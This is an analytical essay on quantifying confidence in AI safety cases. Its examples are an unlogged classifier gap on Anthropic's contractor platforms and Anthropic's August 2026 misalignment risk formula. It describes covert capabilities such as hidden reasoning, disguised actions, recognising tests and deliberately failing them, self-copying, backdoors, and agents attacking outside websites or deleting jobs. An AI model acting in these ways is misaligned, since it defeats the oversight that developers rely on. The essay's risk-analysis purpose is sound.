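Each term is a number from 0 to 1, and a team can give the terms different weights. In their example, one defeater is that past cyber attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. It has a 75% chance of being true, and refuting it would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%. The effort is 0.6, so its score is (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. Another defeater is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 65%, a gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.85, so the team investigates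 the first defeater.

The formula's weakness is that it adds probability and gain. A defeater with a 90% chance of being true, no effect on confidence and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and go to the top of the list. Multiplying the two terms would give it a score of zero. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend checking how much the ranking depends on the weights, which should expose the problem.

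### Are the numbers worth having?

Many safety engineers distrust such figures. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues count 13 who had a negative view of numerical methods and one who had a positive view. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, but had little success and got some implausible results.

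The main objection is that the numbers suggest a precision nobody has. Barrett, Fox and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this. They had 50 copies of the AI model GPT-4o-mini play experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to be true. For seven of the eight, the average was between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs varied by only a few percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, since copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

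A safety case can also score higher by being vague. If a developer splits one vague claim into ten precise ones, the case becomes easier to check, but the calculated confidence usually falls because there are more claims to doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence only after the argument has passed a check of its logic, and then using the figures to compare versions of a case, not as absolute probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues came to agree, and found that the work of producing the numbers improved the case. DeepMind's reviewers instead graded evidence as "weak" or "moderate" because they thought exact figures would be too subjective. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, propose a compromise in which people express their confidence in vague words and a program combines them by explicit rules.

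A verbal rating such as "weak confirmation" also has drawbacks, because nobody can compare it with a decision threshold and two readers may take it to mean very different things. When a figure is too uncertain to state, a developer can still work backwards from the threshold to calculate how strong the evidence would have to be to meet it.

### From a 3% risk to 0.25%

That calculation is one reason to doubt that AI companies will soon produce "high-assurance" safety cases, meaning cases that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose everything known about a very capable AI leaves a 3% chance of catastrophe from scheming, and the most that society should accept is 0.25%. The developer needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of

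(3% / 97%) / (0.25% / 99.75%) ≈ 12.3.

The evidence must be about 12 times as likely to turn up if the AI is safe as if it is dangerous. This ratio depends heavily on the starting probability. If the evidence is a clean test record, the last column gives *D*, the chance that the tests would have caught an existing problem.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.25% | *D* needed |
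|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 44 | 98% |
| 5% | 21 | 95% |
| 3% | 12.3 | 92% |
| 1% | 4 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 50% |

Two experts can therefore agree on every piece of evidence in a safety case and still disagree about whether to release the model. With a ratio of 12.3, an expert who starts at 20% ends at about 2%, eight times the limit, while one who starts at 1% ends at about 0.08%, well below it. A safety case for a catastrophic risk should therefore include its starting probability and the reasons for it, since no test of the model can supply that probability by itself.

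A developer could meet the limit in other ways. Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3.5 each would nearly be enough, because the ratios multiply. Safeguards that prevented 11 out of 12 catastrophes would also cut the risk from 3% to 0.25%. If the limit were 1% instead of 0.25%, a ratio of about 3 would be enough.

Evidence like DeepMind's would fall far short of a ratio of 12. If "weak" support means a ratio of 2, for example, it would lower a probability of 3% to about 1.5%.

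## Eleven months of unlogged contractor traffic at Anthropic

DeepMind's reviewers could look for flaws in the company's argument about scheming because the company had written it down. Flaws are harder to find when they are in a part of the system that the document never mentions. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but it did not mention that those classifiers were not running for about 50,000 people.

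The contractors worked through outside vendors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where they talk to a model and judge its answers. Anthropic uses the results to improve its models. It disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, in August 2026. According to The Next Web, which quotes the report at length, the gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. It covered about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

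### One setting, two safeguards

The contractors' traffic carried a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious conversations reached a reviewer. Anthropic kept the raw transcripts, which made a later search possible. Until someone searched them, there was no chance of noticing misuse through this system, so the absence of recorded misuse put no upper limit on how much had occurred.

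The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for less capable attackers, such as individuals and small groups with limited resources. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people try to get harmful answers from the models.

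Anthropic's 2024 safeguard plans, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe careful vetting as a "compensating control" for users who need a model without its usual filters. The February report also listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among the company's safeguards. That may have been accurate for the exemptions Anthropic knew it had granted, but the setting had in effect exempted another 50,000 people without that vetting.

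The February report also discussed jailbreaks at length. Work on jailbreaks measures how well a classifier performs where it runs, which reduces parameter uncertainty. It cannot show whether the classifier is not running in some places, which is a matter of completeness.

### What the review found

Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming exercises had produced another 378, leaving 62 from other sources.

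Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks, not a few exchanges.

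### How many cases a clean review could miss

Let *r* be the probability that the review catches any one case of misuse. This requires Sonnet 5 to flag the transcript and a person to read it and recognise the problem. If there were *N* cases, the chance of catching none is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

The last column of the table instead starts with a 5% chance that there was exactly one case and a 95% chance that there were none, and shows what the 5% falls to after a clean review.

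| *r* | 95% upper bound on cases | Chance of one case, if it was 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 298 | 4.95% |

A bound of 1.3 means the review could easily have missed one case but probably not two. With biological weapons, one missed case may be enough to cause serious harm. A review with an *r* of 0.1 is nearly useless for this purpose, even though it covered every message.

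None of the detailed accounts of the August report, by The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi, gives a figure for *r*. The closest available evidence is from another Anthropic system, which monitors AI use inside the company. According to thezvi, its second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. A loss that large would mean an *r* below one half, which would put the upper bound above 4.3. But that system looks for misbehaving AI agents, so its error rate shows only that filters of this kind can discard many genuine problems.

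Anthropic already had material for measuring *r*. Red-teamers told to seek biological help had produced known examples of harmful requests, and Sonnet 5 flagged 378 red-teaming transcripts. The model caught 90% of these transcripts if there were 420 in all, but only 10% if there were 3,780. Anthropic could easily publish the total, though the resulting estimate of *r* would probably be too high for real attackers, who have more reason than red-teamers to make their requests look innocent.

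Reading the transcripts that fell just short of the "high risk" cut-off would be much more useful than reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. If staff read 1,000 random exchanges and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of bad exchanges would be 0.3%, which still allows for about 400,000 among 133 million. Staff read only 92 transcripts in the whole review, so they could have lowered the cut-off a long way before there was too much to read.

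### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every case has the same chance of being caught and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another. Both assumptions are doubtful here, starting with the red-teamers. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, a flagged case of misuse by a red-teamer had only an 8% chance of being read. A clean sample of 30 is compatible with up to 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Yet a red-teaming job was the route Anthropic thought an attacker could have used. Even reading all 378 would not have shown whether any red-teamer had bad intentions, because one who did would write much the same requests as an honest one. Checking who the red-teamers were might have told Anthropic more.

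Repeated use makes an attacker easier to catch, but less so when the requests are worded alike. Suppose an attacker needed 20 incriminating conversations and Sonnet 5 had a 10% chance of flagging each one. If the chances were independent, it would flag at least one 88% of the time. But an attacker who had found an innocent way to phrase the first request would probably phrase the other 19 the same way, and the model would miss them all. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because the steps of a weapons project may look harmless one at a time.

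The conversations were short, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The 133 million exchanges average 2,660 for each of the 50,000 people, so a contractor could have had weeks of help in short conversations. The better test is to group the transcripts by person and look for anyone who kept returning to related biological questions. thezvi also doubts that an attacker needs sustained help. Someone stuck on one step might get past it in a single conversation.

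The most likely number of serious cases is probably zero, even though the upper bound is higher. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. If those came from 50 million users, an invented figure, and contractors behaved like everyone else, the expected number among contractors over eleven months would be about 0.4. Anthropic could not tell whether the people behind the 35 efforts intended harm, and those in its published examples were working scientists. Few outsiders could have known that the platforms were unfiltered, so attackers had little reason to look for them.

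### Correcting the February rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to "low", explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The correction is consistent with the review, which had found no clear misuse. The rating describes how likely a catastrophe was given the safeguards in place, and in February those safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believed. If nobody exploited the gap, that was partly luck. Anthropic deserves credit for making the correction when it could have argued that the review's findings made one unnecessary.

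Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gap like this has a 10% chance of coming to light in a given year at a careful company and a 50% chance at a careless one. An observer who thinks the company is 20% likely to be careless should put the chance of a discovery that year at 18%. After one discovery, the observer should raise the probability that the company is careless to 56% and the yearly chance of another discovery to 32%. Fixing the first gap does not lower these figures, because the discovery is still evidence about how the company works. A thorough search for similar gaps could lower them.

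### The missing entry

One entry for the platforms in a missing-evidence register could have exposed the gap. In the table below, the middle column shows what an honest author could have written in February without testing, and the right-hand column shows what a single test would have added.

| Field | Without a test | After one harmful test request |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Human-feedback platforms, open to about 50,000 people vetted by vendors | Same |
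| Blocking classifiers running? | Not checked | No |
| Classifier flags logged? | Not checked | No |
| Last check | Never | Date of the test |
| Assumption in the risk rating | None stated, so in effect no risk | Unfiltered access for anyone a vendor hires |
| Effect on the rating | Unknown | "Very low" becomes "low" |
| Owner | Nobody named | Head of safeguards |

The answers about blocking and logging need to come from a test request, because the settings alone might have looked correct to anyone who thought of the platforms as internal. Each answer also needs its own row, because if logging had stayed on, staff would have seen suspicious conversations getting through and could have closed the gap within weeks.

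Counting classifier flags for each surface would have taken even less effort. Sonnet 5 later flagged 440 transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams, or about 40 a month. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but with red-teamers at work, a month with no flags would have been a sign that the monitoring wasn't working.

### Surfaces that nobody has listed

Somebody has to think of the platforms before the entry can be written, and nobody writing the report in February did. Inventories help because the people who compile them have to examine the systems themselves, not just a list of known worries. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions inventories of encryption in banks and hospitals that found administrator keys still held by former employees. It also describes a gap at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that was much like Anthropic's. GitHub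 had warned users about malicious packages since March 2026, but until August it checked only one family of packages, so users of the others received no warnings, whether or not their packages were safe.

Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring, as ai.rud.is presents it, is a good model for a coverage inventory. It lists a sampling rate for each type of traffic, from every relevant output of common agent tools down to 0.2% of some other traffic. The last row covers "all other traffic", which is sampled at 0.02%, and not consistently. Including a row like that is valuable because the author has to state what happens to everything the other rows leave out.

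A company can also find unlisted traffic by subtraction. If its servers handled 100 million exchanges in a day and its classifiers inspected 99.6 million, then 400,000 went unfiltered, and the company needs to find out where they went. This works even for a surface nobody has thought of, as long as the traffic passes through servers the company counts. It would not reveal someone running a stolen copy of the model elsewhere.

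Outside audits are limited by their scope. METR reviewed the February report while the gap was open or only just closed, but it examined only the section on automated research, so it had no reason to ask about biological classifiers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August report. An auditor who starts from the company's list of safeguards will probably miss whatever the list omits, so the request should include the server totals.

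In April 2026 a tip from outside did alert Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had been possible for several weeks. Contractors are well placed to notice such problems, and a company could pay them for reports, as it already pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks.

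According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged set an agent to work on a sensitive computer cluster. That agent started several others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the logging gap only because of this damage. It thinks the deletion was a mistake by the agent but has no record to confirm it. Finding gaps this way is tolerable when the damage is some lost computing jobs, but not when it could be an epidemic.

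According to thezvi, events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests for cases in which a model had attacked real websites, and it found three. Rep. Casar's office (2026) then asked which models and period the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The last question is again about *r*, since a search that catches half of all incidents and finds three has probably missed about three more. Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

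A margin has to cover whatever these methods miss. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett address this problem for systems such as spacecraft and reactors, whose designers must show that the probability of an accident is below a limit. For example, if past estimates had typically been half the true risk, a company with a limit of 1% should accept only systems with a calculated risk below 0.5%. A company could eventually use a record of corrected ratings, like Anthropic's for February, to work out how large its margin should be.

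## Anthropic's August 2026 misalignment rating and its terms for unknown risks

Anthropic's February Risk Report omitted the contractor platforms because nobody writing it had thought of them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, where it also tried to allow for hidden misalignment in its own models that nobody had found. It split this risk into terms, some for known misbehaviour and others for unknown misbehaviour, and rated the total "low", up from "very low" in every previous assessment since 2025.

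The August assessment covers two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used both heavily for programming, data generation and autonomous tasks.

### How the formula works

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a model, whether or not anyone can observe it. Except for honest mistakes, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable.

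Anthropic considered eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort across safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or tamper with training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

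In simplified notation, the total risk is

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The listed term is the expected harm from accidental misalignment through the eight pathways. The unlisted term covers accidental misalignment that causes a catastrophe some other way. The engineered term covers misalignment that a person or another AI created on purpose.

Anthropic then divides the listed term into three:

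R(listed) = (P × H × U)known + (P × H × U)pervasive + (P × H × U)context

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and U is the share of that harm left unmitigated. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The other two kinds, pervasive and context-dependent, are unknown. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so testers should have had many chances to see it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss.

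thezvi objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that kind would be rare in tests but could be common in real use. He also calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and becomes useful only if somebody can estimate the terms.

### What the terms rest on

The table gives Anthropic's view of each factor and the main support for it.

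| Factor | Anthropic's view | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Known: probability | High | Observation of actual cases |
| Known: harm | Low | Observation, plus judgement about why the models misbehaved |
| Known: share unmitigated | Low | Argument that staff would notice and stop repeated attempts |
| Pervasive: probability | Very low | Tests, plus arguments from earlier models and from training |
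| Pervasive: harm | No separate rating | None |
| Pervasive: share unmitigated | Somewhat low | Judgement |
| Context-dependent: probability × harm | Low | Tests, experience and judgement |
| Context-dependent: share unmitigated | Low | The same argument as for known misalignment |
| Unlisted pathways | Low | Judgement that the list is good enough |
| Engineered misalignment | Low | Argument about difficulty and motive |

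Only the probability of known misalignment is close to a measurement. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but thinks they were trying too hard to complete their tasks rather than pursuing a hidden aim. If that interpretation is wrong, the same cases are evidence of more serious misalignment.

The missing rating for the harm from pervasive misalignment matters less than most missing information, because a reader can set an upper bound on this term by assuming that pervasive misalignment would certainly cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened. The term then depends only on how likely pervasive misalignment is and how much of the harm Anthropic could prevent.

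Anthropic gives four arguments for calling pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely", and so does the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how a model behaves. The particular training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 received makes it "somewhat unlikely", as do attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, which produced behaviour that was easy to spot. Anthropic became less confident in the evidence from those attempts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

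Four moderate arguments can reasonably support a strong conclusion if they fail independently. If each were a check with a 50% chance of revealing pervasive misalignment, all four would miss it one time in 16. But a model might be able to fool every check, as in the DeepMind example, and even a 10% chance of that would raise the chance of missing the misalignment to about one in six.

### One assumption behind several terms

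Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Its evidence is that the models do poorly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing safe moments to act. A model good at these things might also hide its skill in the tests, so a poor score is weaker evidence of inability here than in chemistry. Anthropic accepts that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

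If the claim is false, several terms change together. Clean test results and the clean records of earlier models become much weaker evidence about whether pervasive misalignment exists. Context-dependent misalignment becomes more likely for the same reason. Staff are also less likely to notice harmful actions in time, which raises the unmitigated share of all three kinds. In safety-case terms, this is a single defeater for many claims, and thezvi notes that Anthropic says so itself.

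This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. H is the probability of a catastrophe if that kind of misalignment exists and nobody intervenes. Each product is P × H × U, and the company's limit for the listed term is 0.3%.

| Kind of misalignment | If covert capabilities are weak | If they are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 100% × 50% = 0.05% | 0.5% × 100% × 100% = 0.5% |
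| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% × 4% × 10% = 0.02% | 20% × 4% × 50% = 0.4% |
| Total | 0.08% | 0.95% |

An analyst who varies one factor at a time starts from a total of 0.08% and moves each factor to its value in the last column. Raising the probability of pervasive misalignment from 0.1% to 0.5% has the largest effect, bringing the total to 0.28%. The other four changes give totals between 0.12% and 0.16%. The analyst would conclude that no single unknown can push the risk over the limit.

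But all five factors move together if covert capabilities are strong, and the total is then 0.95%, more than three times the limit. The company should therefore make the shared assumption its own entry in a missing-evidence register, instead of leaving it inside five separate ranges. If *q* is the probability that covert capabilities are strong, the expected risk is

(1 − q) × 0.08% + q × 0.95%.

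This reaches 0.3% when *q* is about 25%, which is the switch point for the assumption. None of the detailed accounts of Anthropic's report includes such a number.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Mythos Preview, had a simpler form of the same problem. The company separately judged how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It described the evidence as coming from several sources, "often independent", but used its tests of covert capabilities in both judgements. If those tests were misleading, both estimates would be too low.

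Another shared assumption, besides the one about covert capabilities, is that researchers know how often models recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may do so more often than its researchers believe. That would weaken both the behavioural tests and the company's confidence that models could not get around its oversight. A model that recognised a test of covert capabilities could deliberately fail it, so the two assumptions could easily be wrong together.

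### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind as practice, before its policy required one. In that pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the models in use in the summer of 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the conclusion to apply to future models within certain limits. Later models got new assessments, with these results:

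| Assessment | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 made four claims. First, Anthropic's standard training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals. Second, its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals. Third, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. Fourth, the model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm under the existing safeguards. Anthropic considered none of the first three claims sufficient alone, and it admitted that its case against context-dependent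 misalignment was weaker.

By April, Anthropic was already giving the argument about earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, because the gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant risk at that level of ability, but that more capable models would require greater rigour.

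The scope of the assessments also changed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations. By April it had excluded them, and the August rating excludes them too. The "low" rating in August therefore doesn't cover all of the risk that Anthropic rated "very low" in February.

Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Both statements could be true. In the example above, if the chance that covert capabilities are strong rises from 5% to 10%, the expected risk rises from 0.12% to 0.17%, but the total if they are weak is still 0.08%. A rating of expected harm should include the chance that the argument is wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommended for the particle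 collider.

Anthropic's knowledge of the incidents was also incomplete. It had already found three attacks in its past tests, and in August it discovered a fourth, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed the relevant set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. At the time of the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.

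A change from "very low" to "low" doesn't specify how much the risk rose. If "very low" meant a risk below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.09% to 0.11% or from 0.01% to 0.9%. The rating also did not consistently follow Anthropic's assessment of the risk. In April Anthropic said that the risk had risen but kept the rating at "very low". The summary of the Mythos 5 system card at first called the alignment risk "low", until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Within two months, in August, Anthropic changed its official rating to "low", while saying that "very low" was probably still justified.

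### How likely was the assessment to find misalignment?

METR agreed with most of these ratings but had more doubts about the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed with the March version that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a serious incident.

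A machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur lists two of the main disagreements. METR thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. Both concern *D*, the chance that the assessment would have revealed misalignment if it existed.

Suppose the initial probability of dangerous misalignment is 5%. After a clean assessment, it falls to 0.5% if *D* is 90%, but only to 2.6% if *D* is 50%. Someone who puts *D* at 50% therefore needs other evidence to reach a similar conclusion. If weeks of public use had an independent 70% chance of exposing the problem and no incidents occurred, the 2.6% would fall to 0.8%. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on the rating while disagreeing about how much the assessment supported it.

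METR also reviewed the August analysis, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It calls the review "relatively lightweight" and says it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. This agreement is useful, but METR had no independent access to the evidence, so its review cannot show whether that evidence was complete.

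METR had much more access when it assessed the risk from automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic had said the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for faster AI progress, but METR thought they might already have.

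### Can anyone estimate the unlisted term?

Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient" to address the unlisted pathways. In practice, this means its staff thought carefully about how a catastrophe could happen and these eight pathways were the best they could find. That is a good reason to study the eight first, but it provides little evidence about how much risk lies outside them. Lewis and colleagues found the same completeness problem in the reactor study, and Anthropic has much less operating experience to draw on.

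thezvi compares the difficulty to testing an AI on questions it has already practised. If a company prepares for eight specific dangers, its success against those eight is poor evidence that it could handle a ninth. A fairer test is to compare the list with problems that came to light after the company wrote it. Anthropic had the same eight pathways in its February report on Opus 4.6, and none of them describes a model breaking into an outsider's computer while trying to complete a test. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating were therefore mostly outside the list behind the rating. They were not catastrophes, so they do not prove that a catastrophic pathway is missing, but they are a reason to put the unlisted term above zero.

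A record of serious incidents would allow a rough estimate of the unlisted term. Suppose that 10 incidents come to light after the company fixes its list, and two of them fit none of the pathways. If catastrophes followed the same pattern, the unlisted term would be a quarter of the listed one, and the 0.08% in the example would become 0.1%. Catastrophes may not follow the pattern of smaller incidents, and 10 cases are very few, so the company should give the result as a range. Others could still check the count and correct it over time, which they cannot do with a judgement that the list is sufficient.

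Anthropic calls the risk from engineered misalignment "low" because inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi points out that a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the total risk is at least "low" and the arguments could not have supported a "very low" rating for the whole. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to apply only to the eight pathways, but then it was comparing ratings of two different things. thezvi also doubts the argument about motive, since someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

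He also objects to the term for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers the harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but by definition no check has yet detected unknown pervasive misalignment. Anyone estimating the unmitigated share must therefore assume that those checks failed, and should be less confident than usual in the remaining safeguards. In the example above, raising that share from 50% to 100% only doubles a small term. The increase matters much more if the probability of pervasive misalignment is also higher than expected.

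thezvi concluded that the overall risk was at least "low", and leaned towards "medium". He had expected stronger arguments from a company with so much inside information, so reading these made him slightly less confident. This is sound reasoning if Anthropic published its best evidence, though it had also redacted parts of the report. He nevertheless praised the company for disclosing alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

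Anthropic's formula made these objections possible, which is the best argument for its approach. If the company had published only the word "low", nobody could have seen that one claim about covert capabilities supports so many others, or that the engineered term sets a minimum for the total. Anthropic also gave the unlisted and engineered risks their own terms instead of leaving them out. It could make the terms more useful by tying them to decisions. On planted code weaknesses, for example, the company wrote that it believed mitigation should be possible and that it would invest the resources if required. thezvi asked it to specify when mitigation would be required and what it would then have to do, and to commit to doing it.

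## What rules and templates require about risks nobody has measured

Anthropic's policy did not require it to give unlisted pathways a separate term in its August assessment. Rules on AI risk differ in how much a developer must record about what it has not measured, and in whether anyone can enforce this. Three of the main documents are a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

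### What each document asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives the most direct instruction. It lists outcomes for an organisation to aim at, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation should choose ways to measure the risks it has already identified, starting with the most significant, and any that "will not – or cannot – be measured" should be "properly documented". NIST's online companion, *Measure*, adds that the record should include a justification. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet, but its outcome is only that organisations consider ways of tracking them.

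For the office agent in the release example, a note reading "hidden instructions not tested, no time" would arguably satisfy MEASURE 1.1. The company would not have to give a range, state what it assumed instead or work out whether the gap could change its decision. NIST also wants an organisation to show that its residual risk is within its tolerance. It defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but does not explain how to calculate that sum when one of the risks has not been measured. The company could therefore record the missing test and still report a total residual risk of 0.6%.

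The EU's code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning harm on a very large scale. A developer that signs the code estimates the probability and severity of harm for each such risk, in numbers or words, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with the margin included. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a model report, which must justify accepting the risks, describe the margin and explain the uncertainties about how people will use the model. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much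 like the review triggers in a missing-evidence register.

The code calls for an appropriate margin but doesn't set its size, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not make confident predictions about buffers with its techniques. It replaced the number with a more general requirement. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists better quantitative risk assessment as an open problem, partly because it would reduce the need for large margins.

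Anthropic's current policy prescribes the contents of its risk reports in detail but has no item for unmeasured risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish how it chooses which threats to assess, its evidence about each model, its safeguards and their effectiveness, and the risk that remains. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. This covers cases like the contractor platforms, but only after somebody has found them. Anthropic could report a gap in the evidence under "any other considerations material to our risk analysis" if it thinks the gap is material.

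Under the policy, staff give feedback on a report's weaknesses, including "analytical gaps" and places that need more evidence, before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later receive this feedback, but Anthropic does not have to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff pointed out a gap and the executives accepted it.

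| | NIST framework | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Developers that sign, if their models pose systemic risk | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Who can check | Anyone the organisation invites | The EU's AI Office | At least 200 employees, the board and the trust; outside reviewers in some cases |
| Legal force | None of its own | A way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | None of its own |
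| Latest version | 1.0, from 2023, which NIST was revising as of August 2026 | July 2025 | 3.4, from July 2026 |

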